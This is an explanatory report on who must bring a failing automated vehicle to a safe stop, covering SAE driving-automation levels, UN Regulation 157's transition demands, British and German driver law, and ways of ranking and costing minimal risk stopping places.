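# Who must bring a failing automated system to a safe state: fallback duty and minimal risk conditions on roads, rails, water and in the air, and for AI agents

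## What a fallback is and what a scheme has to settle

Automated systems that drive cars, run metro trains, steer ships and fly drones all sometimes fail or meet conditions they were not designed for. A fallback then either continues the task by other means or moves the system to a state in which it endangers people less. In an ordinary car, the driver has to do this. When software does the driving, a standard, a law or a design has to determine who or what must do it. This report calls that obligation the fallback duty, a term that no standard uses.

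### One failure, from detection to standstill

A car is travelling on a motorway at 108 km/h. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole real-time driving task, is in control, and the person in the driver's seat is reading. The forward radar fails. Until a self-check detects the fault, the car travels 30 metres every second with incomplete sensor data about the road ahead.

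What happens next depends on the car's design. Some cars need a person to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard better known as SAE J3016, gives an example of this fault in which the ADS alerts the person and drives on at a lower speed for several seconds so that they can take over in an orderly way. In other cars, the ADS uses its remaining sensors to pull onto the shoulder, then stops, turns on the hazard lights and summons help.

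The car is now stopped a few feet from moving traffic, and its radar has failed. Somebody still has to find out whether the fault has cleared and whether the passengers are well, and then decide whether the car can drive on or needs a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that most publications on such manoeuvres do not cover what happens after the vehicle stops.

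A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its designers built it for (roads, weather, speeds, times of day). The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the movement from normal driving to standstill. A fallback's end state is the state in which it finishes. For cars, this is usually a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Other industries need the wider term "end state" because a drone in mid-air, for example, cannot pull over.

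### Stopping, carrying on, and carrying on with less

Engineers sort responses to a fault by what the system can still do afterwards. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and enters a defined, safe condition. A fail-operational system continues at full performance, typically because a redundant part takes over. In degraded operation (or "fail-degraded"), the system continues at reduced performance, as when a combustion engine switches to limp-home mode and the car finishes its trip slowly.

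*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that many papers on automated vehicles used these words without defining them, and that others gave conflicting definitions. Its own taxonomy applies four tests in order: whether there is a fault, whether the system can maintain a safe state despite it, whether the system still provides its specified function and, if so, whether its performance reaches the level expected of a fault-free system. A system that cannot maintain a safe state after a fault is "fail-unsafe", whatever else it can still do.

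Their example is a steering system in which two electric motors turn the wheels, with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism lets it turn freely so that it cannot resist motor B. Motor A is fail-safe because it has stopped working in a harmless way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full range of torque that the car requires. If B can supply only part of that range, but enough to steer safely, the steering is degraded.

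So the label applies to a particular level of the machine and a particular combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues stress that a single combination the designers did not cover invalidates a label attached to an entire system. Calling a whole car "fail-operational" therefore implies that its designers covered every combination of faults.

Usage still varies. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) classifies pulling over onto the shoulder as degraded operation, since the car is still driving while it does so, and reserves "fail-safe" for an immediate transition to standstill. Under the 2021 definitions, a car that pulls over and parks has given up its task, and it counts as fail-safe if the place where it parks is safe. This report uses the 2021 definitions from here on because they are based on what remains once the movement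 is over, which makes them easier to apply across industries.

### Five questions for any scheme

Any arrangement for fallback, on road, rail, water or in the air, has to answer five questions:

1. What triggers the fallback?
2. Who must act?
3. How long do they have?
4. What end state counts?
5. Who may release the system from that state?

The list and its order were created for this report to compare different industries, and do not come from any standard. The answers depend on one another.

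FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that draws on an international technical specification, lists two triggers for a fallback: the vehicle breaches the limits of its ODD, or the driving system suffers a failure that affects its performance. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a fallback, including flash ice, lost radio connections and worn road markings. They could not fit all of them under those two headings, so they added a third group for events that the design never considered, such as a passenger behaving carelessly.

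Even within the car industry, sources differ on who must act. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares them. SAE assigns the task of reaching the minimal risk condition to either a user or the automated driving system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 21448 names no actor in its definition, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 treats the manoeuvre as a capability of the driving system. Another design gives the task to a separate, dedicated system, which is useful because the component that has failed may be the one that would otherwise have to perform the manoeuvre.

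EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after an operator or the vehicle's self-checks have confirmed that the cause is gone.

Each industry also has a scheme for grading its systems. SAE International defines six levels for cars, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation without a restricted ODD), according to which parts of the driving and the fallback the person is responsible for. Rail engineers use Grades of Automation from 0, where a driver proceeds by sight, to 4, where the train needs no staff aboard. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has worked with four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated functions to a ship whose own system makes the decisions. European drone rules have three categories (open, specific and certified), based on the risk of the flight rather than how much of it software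 controls.

A grade leaves most of the five questions open. SAE's document is explicitly a taxonomy and imposes no requirements, so the duty it describes binds someone only where a law, a contract or a manufacturer's design adopts it.

### When a person can hold the duty

A scheme can assign the duty to a person on paper whatever the circumstances. Whether the person can discharge it is a matter of arithmetic:

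*time to notice + time to regain control + time to complete the manoeuvre < time until harm*

Time to notice runs from the failure until an alert reaches the person. Time to regain control runs from the alert until the person first deliberately uses the steering wheel or brake. Driving researchers call this takeover time. Time until harm is the time left before harm occurs if nobody acts.

Suppose the car with the dead radar is travelling at 30 metres per second, and roadworks close both its lane and the shoulder 600 metres ahead, 20 seconds away. The intended end state is a stop on the shoulder before the roadworks. Reaching it takes four seconds to move across and eight to brake gently. These figures are illustrative.

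| | Driver glancing at a phone | Driver deep in a film |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 1 s | 1 s |
| Time to regain control | 3 s | 12 s |
| Time to complete the manoeuvre | 12 s | 12 s |
| Total | 16 s | 25 s |
| Time until harm | 20 s | 20 s |
| Condition | holds, 4 s to spare | fails by 5 s |

The condition is somewhat strict, because braking also delays the collision. Comparing distances corrects for this. The slower driver travels 390 metres before touching the controls, 120 more while moving across to the shoulder and another 120 while braking. That is 630 metres, and only 600 are available, so the driver still fails, but by less. The driver does have time for a hard stop in the lane, which would take only about five seconds and 75 metres. This driver can therefore hold the duty only if a stop in a live lane counts as an acceptable end state.

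Three seconds is close to the average takeover time that studies find. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a meta-analysis with an average of 2.72 seconds. The mean times of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so twelve seconds is slow but plausible. The distributions also have a long tail on the slow side, so a designer who allows only enough time for the average driver will leave a fair number of drivers with too little.

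One remedy is to warn the driver earlier. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. From those recommendations, the reviewers calculate a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the allowance is for what the driver does after taking over. Earlier warnings help only up to a point, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Another remedy is to slow the car while the alert sounds, as in SAE's example, which gives the driver more time before harm occurs. If neither remedy is enough, the person cannot do the job, and assigning it to them anyway only determines who gets the blame.

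The same inequality applies to machines, but the times are shorter. In automotive engineering, the limit is called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes it as the time before a failure becomes critical, within which the system must reach a safe state. Shinde and colleagues propose that manufacturers record, for each kind of fault and each kind of road, how long the system took to detect the fault, start the manoeuvre and reach the end state, and where the vehicle stopped. These records would be used to compare the fallback the architecture is meant to provide with the one the tests support. A blocked shoulder or sun glare can make the two differ. If they differ enough, the manufacturer would have to change the design, narrow the ODD or give up the claim for that road and that fault. No standard requires this,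 but it would let outsiders check a manufacturer's claim about how much time is available.

### Why the least risk available may still be too much

A minimal risk condition can still be unsafe. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk", so its risk must fall below a threshold that people accept. A minimal risk condition has no such threshold. It is the best end state the vehicle can reach at that moment, even if that state is poor. Brettin and colleagues build on this distinction in their 2026 paper on remotely driven cars, where a minimal risk condition does not qualify as a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold.

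Suppose society accepts a risk of up to 10 on some scale, and that driving on without radar scores 80, stopping in the lane 30 and stopping on a wide shoulder 6. Where there is a shoulder, the car stops there, and its minimal risk condition is also a safe state. In a tunnel with no shoulder, the lowest-risk option is to stop in the lane. The manoeuvre works as designed, but the car is not in a safe state because the risk is three times the accepted limit.

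Official texts have differed on this. Stolte and colleagues report that the draft of ISO 21448 equated the two ideas, whereas ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. Regulators and manufacturers still dispute where the threshold should lie and which stops count as minimal risk.

Much of the risk of a stopped vehicle comes from other road users. An earlier study, which shares several authors with the teleoperation paper, simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. The study varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the car behind reacted, and concluded that under its assumptions this fallback could count as unsafe.

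In the spring of 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and gave no cause beyond a "system malfunction", so it is unclear whether the cars carried out a planned manoeuvre or stopped working, though the passengers' position was the same either way.

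One of them read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The assessment should include that delay too. Kröger and Brettin cite work on judging a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles resort to it, how dangerous the stopping place is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. On that view, a stop in a live lane may be tolerable for two minutes but not for an hour.

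## The person as fallback: drivers at SAE Levels 1 to 3

At Levels 1 to 3 of driving automation, a person holds the fallback duty. The levels differ in what that person is doing when something fails and how much notice they get.

At Level 1, software either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2 it does both. At both levels the driver watches the road and supervises the software throughout, so the fallback is for the driver to resume all of the driving, and the driver may have to do this without notice. In J3016, SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 steering feature whose camera can no longer read the lane markings. The warning appears just as the feature switches off, so the driver has to steer immediately, which someone already watching the road can usually do.

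At Level 3, the ADS does all of the driving within its ODD, and the person no longer has to watch. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user. They must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond when the ADS alerts them or when a failure is evident. Once they take over, they are the driver again.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Steering or speed | Steering and speed | The whole driving task, within the ODD |
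| What the person does meanwhile | Drives the rest, supervises | Watches the road, supervises | Stays receptive to alerts and evident failures |
| Who performs the fallback | Driver | Driver | Fallback-ready user |
| Notice before the software lets go | None promised | None promised | At least several seconds after an alert |

These definitions come from SAE International's April 2021 edition, which was still current in March 2026. ISO publishes a technically equivalent version jointly with SAE International, and has marked it for revision but not yet replaced it.

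### Why software that can drive may still need a person

SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and an ADS that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback. After a sensor fails or the road changes, the car may need different capabilities from the ones it was using.

In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene. The feature can follow a queue of cars but cannot drive in these conditions, so it issues a request to intervene, SAE's term for the alert that signals a fallback-ready user to take over promptly. The user steers around the crash and drives on. The car never stops, so there is no minimal risk condition. A Level 3 fallback can therefore end with the user driving normally, and the user decides whether the car needs to stop.

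Some Level 3 cars can stop by themselves in favourable places, such as where there is a clear shoulder next to the lane. SAE still classes them as Level 3 because they depend on the person where there is no shoulder. It also rejects labels such as "partial Level 4", since a fractional level would make it unclear who has to act. According to SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, the main changes in the 2021 edition included language to clarify the distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

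A level reflects what the manufacturer intended, and SAE does not think any set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A user's failings do not change the level, so a person who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user. The level therefore specifies who is supposed to act, but not whether they have enough time.

### Receptive, but not watching

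SAE expects the fallback-ready user to be receptive, meaning that they can reliably turn their attention to a signal when one comes. It does not expect them to monitor the road or the ADS. SAE compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which does not require monitoring the telephone. By contrast, a driver using adaptive cruise control must watch both the road and the system, and cannot wait for an alert.

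The signal to take over may also come from the car itself. Suppose the left front tyre bursts while a Level 3 ADS is driving in stop-and-go traffic. The fallback-ready user feels the car pull hard to the left and steers onto the shoulder, whether or not the ADS has issued a request to intervene. In another version of the example, the user also turns on the hazard lights and achieves a minimal risk condition by stopping on the shoulder. SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of the left door mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the ADS drives.

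So the user helps detect faults that the ADS may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part. For the same reason, SAE expects a Level 3 ADS to hand over the driving whenever the user asks, while a Level 4 ADS may delay, for example until the car is out of a tight curve.

Relying on the driver to notice "evident" faults without an alert is probably the weakest part of the Level 3 arrangement. A burst tyre and a missing mirror glass are easy cases, but the word "evident" gives little guidance on the many faults between them. A tyre that loses pressure slowly might cause a slight pull that a driver would feel through the steering wheel, but a person absorbed in a film, with their hands in their lap, might feel nothing. A designer cannot help this person by sounding the alert earlier, because there may be no alert.

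### From the request to the last stop

When the ADS detects the problem, a Level 3 fallback follows a fixed order. Suppose the traffic jam clears and the cars ahead speed up, which takes the jam feature outside its ODD. The ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for "at least several seconds". J3016 contains no exact figure. If the user takes over during this time, the fallback succeeds. If they do not, the ADS disengages after what SAE calls an appropriate time.

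The car may then still have what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop in its current lane and turns on the hazard lights. SAE explicitly assigns this stop to the vehicle and not to the ADS, even though software presumably does the braking in both cases.

SAE describes two situations in which the strategy applies. In one, a catastrophic event has disabled the ADS, such as the failure of the main power supply and then the backup, so some other part of the car has to brake. In the other, the user has failed to respond, and the ADS may be working perfectly. SAE still does not count the stop as something the ADS does, because it comes after the ADS has disengaged. This keeps Level 3 distinct from Level 4, because the fallback at Level 3 depends at least sometimes on a person, and a feature that could always perform the fallback itself would be Level 4.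 The ADS need not have separate hardware, as SAE acknowledges that it may share processors and code with the rest of the vehicle.

SAE says that vehicles may have a failure mitigation strategy, but places the strategy outside the scope of its taxonomy, so a car without one can still be Level 3. If the user of such a car sleeps through the request to intervene, the ADS eventually disengages, and J3016 does not provide for what follows. Any requirement that the car then stop must come from another source.

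### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These systems fit SAE's description of Level 3 because they hand the driving back to a person. The original rules, in force from 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre (the regulation's term is "minimum risk manoeuvre").

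The driver acts first, but a manufacturer cannot get approval unless the car stops when the driver fails to respond. The regulation assigns this stop to the automated system, whereas SAE would assign it to the vehicle.

The regulation's term for the request to intervene is "transition demand". It begins with a visual signal and a sound or a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops at once. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. The system keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it does not normally stop. If the driver has still not responded ten seconds after the demand began, the manoeuvre may start.

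During the manoeuvre, the hazard lights come on and the system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It must choose the stopping place that minimises risk as far as circumstances allow, which may be the shoulder or the car's own lane.

The distances are considerable. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it grows much faster than the speed does:

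| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled during the 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance, rounded | 200 m | 525 m |
| Total time | 14 s | 19 s |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds. A car that instead slows gently from 130 km/h during that time, at 1 m/s², needs about 396 metres in all, roughly a quarter less.

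An obstacle may appear much closer than 525 metres, so the regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane without relying on the driver, at any speed at which it operates. It must also brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. The ten seconds are for problems that develop more slowly. When a problem is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing.

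Ten seconds is slightly longer than the 8.65-second average allowance in the review by Liang and colleagues, but some drivers need more. The film-watcher in the earlier example, who needed 12 seconds, would fare better here. At 130 km/h, that driver would take the wheel two seconds into the braking, when the car had slowed to about 100 km/h with its hazard lights flashing. The regulation lets drivers take over during the manoeuvre, and if they never do, the car stops. Missing the deadline therefore no longer leads directly to a crash, though the stopping place may carry its own risk.

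Severe failures are the exception. If an electronic control unit fails, or the car loses its power supply or suddenly loses tyre pressure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately and may brake harder. A car with a burst tyre can therefore begin to stop without waiting for the driver to feel the pull, whereas SAE's example relies on the driver to notice it. But the regulation recognises that the system may then be unable to meet the other requirements, and requires it only to aim for a safe handover to the driver, who has the least time to take over in these cases.

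The regulation also goes further than SAE on receptivity by requiring the car to check for it. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the system issues a transition demand. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, conscious head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these have confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds, the system starts a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

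A driver who falls asleep immediately after passing the checks could go unnoticed for 30 seconds. The warning could run for another 15, and the car would then wait at least ten more before starting the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system drives normally throughout, so the lack of a working human fallback matters only if something else goes wrong in that time.

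During a transition demand, the system can switch off once the driver has taken hold of the steering wheel and the car has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Touching the pedals is not enough. After switching off, the system must not switch to a lower level of assistance that continues to steer or control the speed. This rule prevents drivers from wrongly believing that the car is still doing part of the driving.

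If the system completes the manoeuvre, it switches off and the car stays where it is until someone moves it manually. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. The regulation therefore allows the driver who failed to respond to move the car without anyone else checking on them first.

The current version of these rules took effect on 4 January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists four later amendments. Its summaries cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles, but do not mention the ten-second wait or the braking limit. A fifth amendment was due for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the UN's new general regulation on automated driving,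 No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs also lists changes to approval procedures and safety management for a vote in March 2027.

### What the law asks of the person in the seat

Regulation 157 governs vehicle approval, while national law determines what the person inside may do and what happens to them if they do not respond.

In Great Britain, the government keeps a list of vehicles that can lawfully drive themselves. Under the Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a vehicle drives itself if no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored". The agency expects cars with a Regulation 157 approval to pass this test if the United Kingdom is part of their ODD, although officials decide case by case. SAE's distinction between monitoring and staying receptive to an alert has legal weight here, because no Level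 3 car could pass if receptivity counted as monitoring.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the seat a distinct legal status, that of user-in-charge. A user-in-charge is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The way the car drives itself does not make them guilty of a driving offence, and this immunity continues for a set period after a transition demand. When the period ends, they become answerable for the driving again, even if they have not touched the controls. This gives them a strong reason to respond in time, but anyone who needs longer than the set period becomes liable before they have regained control.

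Germany's Road Traffic Act still calls the person who activates the system the driver, even while the system steers. Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it. They must also take over when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. This second duty closely resembles SAE's expectation about evident failures, and its limits are similarly unclear. A driver can breach it without receiving an alert, and a court would then have to decide how obvious the circumstances were to someone who was legally allowed to look away.

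## The automated system as fallback: SAE Levels 4 and 5

At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS holds the fallback duty. The vehicle can be empty, and anyone inside can be asleep or unqualified to drive. A Level 4 system must also respond when it is about to leave its ODD, which a Level 5 system doesn't need to do because its ODD is unrestricted. The ADS doesn't have to wait for a human to respond, but its choice of end state matters more because there may be no driver to move the car if it stops in a bad place.

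### From the fault to the call for help

If a driverless taxi's main power supply fails at 120 km/h on a motorway, the taxi's self-checks must detect the failure before the taxi can respond. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets minimum requirements for the manoeuvre that follows, but it does not cover how to detect a failure or when to start the manoeuvre. The stated reason is that there are too many possible causes of failure and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them.

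The ADS then has to work out whether it can finish the trip. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, describes how redundant parts let a car complete its trip after some failures, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain types of road. ISO treats the MRM as a last resort, used when the ADS cannot keep driving. Once the manoeuvre starts, the ADS cannot return to normal operation by itself. Presumably this prevents a car with an intermittent fault from repeatedly braking to stop and then speeding up again. A temporary stop within the ODD, for example because conditions have changed, does not count as an MRM.

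If the trip has to end, the ADS chooses a manoeuvre. ISO's aim is the safest achievable stop, which may not be the quickest, and the car may break traffic rules to achieve it, for example by stopping in a lane. A patent reproduced by USPTO.report describes one way to choose. A computer ranks the possible manoeuvres, including stopping in the current lane, by expected risk and keeps updating the distance to the place where each would end. It treats a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle at that place as a hazard. The patent is not evidence that any car on the road works this way.

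Some simpler fallbacks skip this assessment and just brake. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called an MRM, even though it can end in a minimal risk condition. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which simulates a remotely driven car that brakes when it loses its connection, treats such braking as a design problem. Under ISO 21448, a fallback that cannot deal safely with foreseeable situations can be an "insufficiency of specification". The fallback may therefore be defective even if the car brakes exactly as designed, for instance if there is often a truck close behind it.

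The taxi's backup power limits how long it can look for a better stopping place. In the consortium's example, a car in stop-and-go traffic uses up its reserve before it can reach the side of the road. The consortium recommends that a car always keep enough power for a controlled stop, including from speeds of around 120 km/h. At 4 m/s², the braking limit in Regulation 157, a stop from that speed takes just over eight seconds and 139 metres. If the taxi's reserve lasts 90 seconds (an illustrative figure), it has about 80 seconds to try to reach the shoulder before it must brake wherever it is.

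The ADS also needs backup computing, because it can't perform the fallback if it loses its computing capability. Another part of the vehicle then has to stop the car under the failure mitigation strategy described in the previous section. The consortium groups this failure with the loss of backup power after the main supply has failed and with a cyberattack for which the car has no countermeasure. In all three cases, it prefers stopping the car in its path to letting it coast until it stops or hits something.

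Collision avoidance runs independently throughout the manoeuvre, so the taxi can still brake hard for an obstacle. Once the taxi has stopped, something must hold it in place without electrical power, because a car on a slope might otherwise roll away when its battery runs out. The taxi then turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. ISO also requires the car to communicate its status to people inside and outside.

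A passenger can cause a similar stop by pressing an emergency button, for example if there is a fire in the cabin or another passenger threatens them. The consortium does not count this as a fallback, so the stop is not a minimal risk condition, even if the car ends up in the same lane with the same traffic behind it.

### Ranking the places where a car can stop

ISO 23793-1 divides manoeuvres into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. It sets detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest types, both of which end in a traffic lane. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes along its current heading, and in an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane.

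The difference matters on a bend with a radius of, say, 1,000 metres, where a car that braked in a straight line from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² would finish almost 10 metres to one side of its original path, more than two lane widths. ISO sets requirements for operating speed and detection capability even for this simplest type. It also provides for a change of type during the manoeuvre, which a car would need, for example, if the shoulder it was heading for turned out to be blocked.

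The consortium has two similar categories. In "park vehicle", the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects well enough to leave the driving lane and park. In "stop-in-path", it can only make a controlled stop in its lane or path. The consortium prefers parking but accepts stop-in-path when, for example, an axle breaks, redundant sensors contradict one another, or a flood blocks the road. It leaves open how long a car should keep trying to park, and asks standards bodies to develop criteria for this.

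Two categories may be too few. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions to deal with the different ways a system can degrade. They start from the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer can use the ODD to limit what this argument has to cover, but the argument then holds only if the system has ways of staying within its ODD, such as a minimal risk condition. A hierarchy lets designers plan for different failures. A car that has lost a side-facing sensor may no longer be able to change lanes safely but may still be able to follow its lane to a quieter place, whereas a car that has lost its steering has fewer options.

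Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, offers a finer ranking in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. It runs from stopping in place to stopping outside a hospital emergency department. Which of these counts as minimal risk would depend on the circumstances. For example, driving to a hospital would make sense if a passenger were having a heart attack, but not if the car simply had a faulty radar.

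| | Stops in the traffic lane | Stops outside it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | Straight stop, in-lane stop | Road-shoulder stop |
| Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium | Stop-in-path | Park vehicle |
| Walker Smith | In place, in an active lane | Narrow shoulder, wide shoulder, parking lot, hospital emergency department |

A ranking shows which stops are better than others, but it doesn't set the minimum a system must achieve to have done its job.

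### Why Level 3 disappears if every stop counts

Walker Smith argues that SAE's definitions undermine the levels by leaving open what counts as a minimal risk condition. J3016 says that the minimal risk condition at Levels 4 and 5 will vary with the failure, the ODD and the operating conditions. He takes this to mean that the minimal risk condition is whatever state the particular ADS can reach at the time.

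On that reading, an ADS that can stop at all always reaches a minimal risk condition. If a car is designed to stop only in its current lane, stopping there satisfies the definition, because the result is judged against the car's own limitations. Level 4 is defined by the ability of the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition without a person, so any ADS that reliably stops when its user fails to respond would be Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. Cars approved under Regulation 157 would be reclassified as Level 4, since they must stop if the driver does not respond and may do so in their own lane.

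SAE avoids this result by attributing such a stop to the vehicle, not the ADS. ISO 23793-1 shows how hard that distinction is to maintain, because the same stop could fit two of its descriptions. Its introduction includes a Level 3 user's failure to take over among the events after which the ADS starts an MRM. Its definitions, copied from SAE, assign the stop after a user's prolonged failure to take over to a vehicle function outside the ADS.

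Walker Smith's remedy is to split the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the constraints of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the state the car should reach given the same constraints except those of the ADS. If a Level 4 feature cannot reach the expected condition, it has failed, but it should still reduce the risk as far as it can.

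He applies this to three cases. In each, a Level 4 car stops in an active lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help:

| What happens | What keeps the car from the shoulder | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | The vehicle | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | The surroundings | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
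| A deer strike destroys critical sensors | The ADS | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

With a broken driveshaft or a blocked road, even a perfectly working ADS could do no better, so the car has met expectations. After the deer strike, the car can still drive to the shoulder, but the ADS can no longer detect whether the way is clear. The ADS has therefore failed, even though stopping in the lane may be the best it can still do.

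A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane. Walker Smith accepts this comparison only up to a point, because engineers can design an ADS to withstand the loss of a sensor but cannot redesign people. Safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail, so he considers some failures of this kind acceptable, but he still counts them as failures.

At minimum, then, a car that cannot finish its trip should stop outside an active lane unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. This standard is the same at every level, but the human driver must meet it up to Level 3 and the ADS from Level 4. A Level 3 car may still stop in its lane if the driver does nothing, but its manufacturer has not promised that it will reliably do better. Poor design does not lower the standard. If the main power supply fails and an ADS lacks adequate backup power, the car is still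 expected to stop on the shoulder, and the lack of power only explains why it did not get there.

Walker Smith admits that it is hard to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. He asks whether a brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes on command, belongs to the ADS, and whether the answer changes if a conventional car would have the same part. The line is even harder to draw in a vehicle designed for automation from the start, with all its systems closely integrated. He argues in defence that J3016 already depends on this line when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle. He would also bring failure mitigation by a partly disabled ADS within J3016, but leave outside it a stop by the vehicle after the ADS has failed completely.

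The consortium accepts a stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition when redundant sensors contradict one another. Under Walker Smith's definitions, that would usually be a failure of the ADS, because a working ADS could have reached the shoulder. The consortium also accepts such a stop when an actuator does not carry out its command. Whether that is an ADS failure depends on whether the actuator belongs to the ADS or to the rest of the vehicle, a question Walker Smith leaves open. The consortium's example of a car that exhausts its reserve power in stop-and-go traffic is even harder to classify. Traffic is part of the surroundings, but a larger battery might have been enough, and the battery could belong to either the ADS or the rest of the vehicle.

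The distinction still seems worth having, because without it a manufacturer could lower the standard for its own car by leaving out a backup sensor. Any disputes would at least be about a particular component, and engineers and courts are used to settling those.

### What a stopping place costs

Stopping when in doubt is still the usual approach. As Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out, safety frameworks for automated vehicles mostly aim to avoid collisions and to slow or stop the vehicle when it is uncertain, which does reduce the immediate risk of a crash. A car that has stopped can still be hit, however, so a comparison of stopping places has to include the time it spends there. A simple measure is:

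*risk = how often fallbacks occur × hazard per minute at the stopping place × minutes until cleared*

The following example uses illustrative figures to compare two fleets that perform fallbacks equally often. One always stops in a live motorway lane, and the other always reaches the shoulder.

| | Live lane | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks per million km | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a collision per minute | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
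| Minutes until cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Expected collisions per million km | 0.1 | 0.006 |

A minute stopped in the lane is 50 times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder. The recovery crew reaches a car in the lane three times as fast because it is blocking traffic, so each stop there is about 17 times as risky overall. To match the shoulder, the operator would have to clear the lane within 72 seconds, which is unrealistic if a tow truck has to come. The operator could instead reduce the number of fallbacks. A fleet that stopped in the lane only 0.6 times per million kilometres would have the same total risk as one that pulled onto the shoulder ten times over that distance. A regulator comparing fleets therefore needs to consider both where cars stop and how often.

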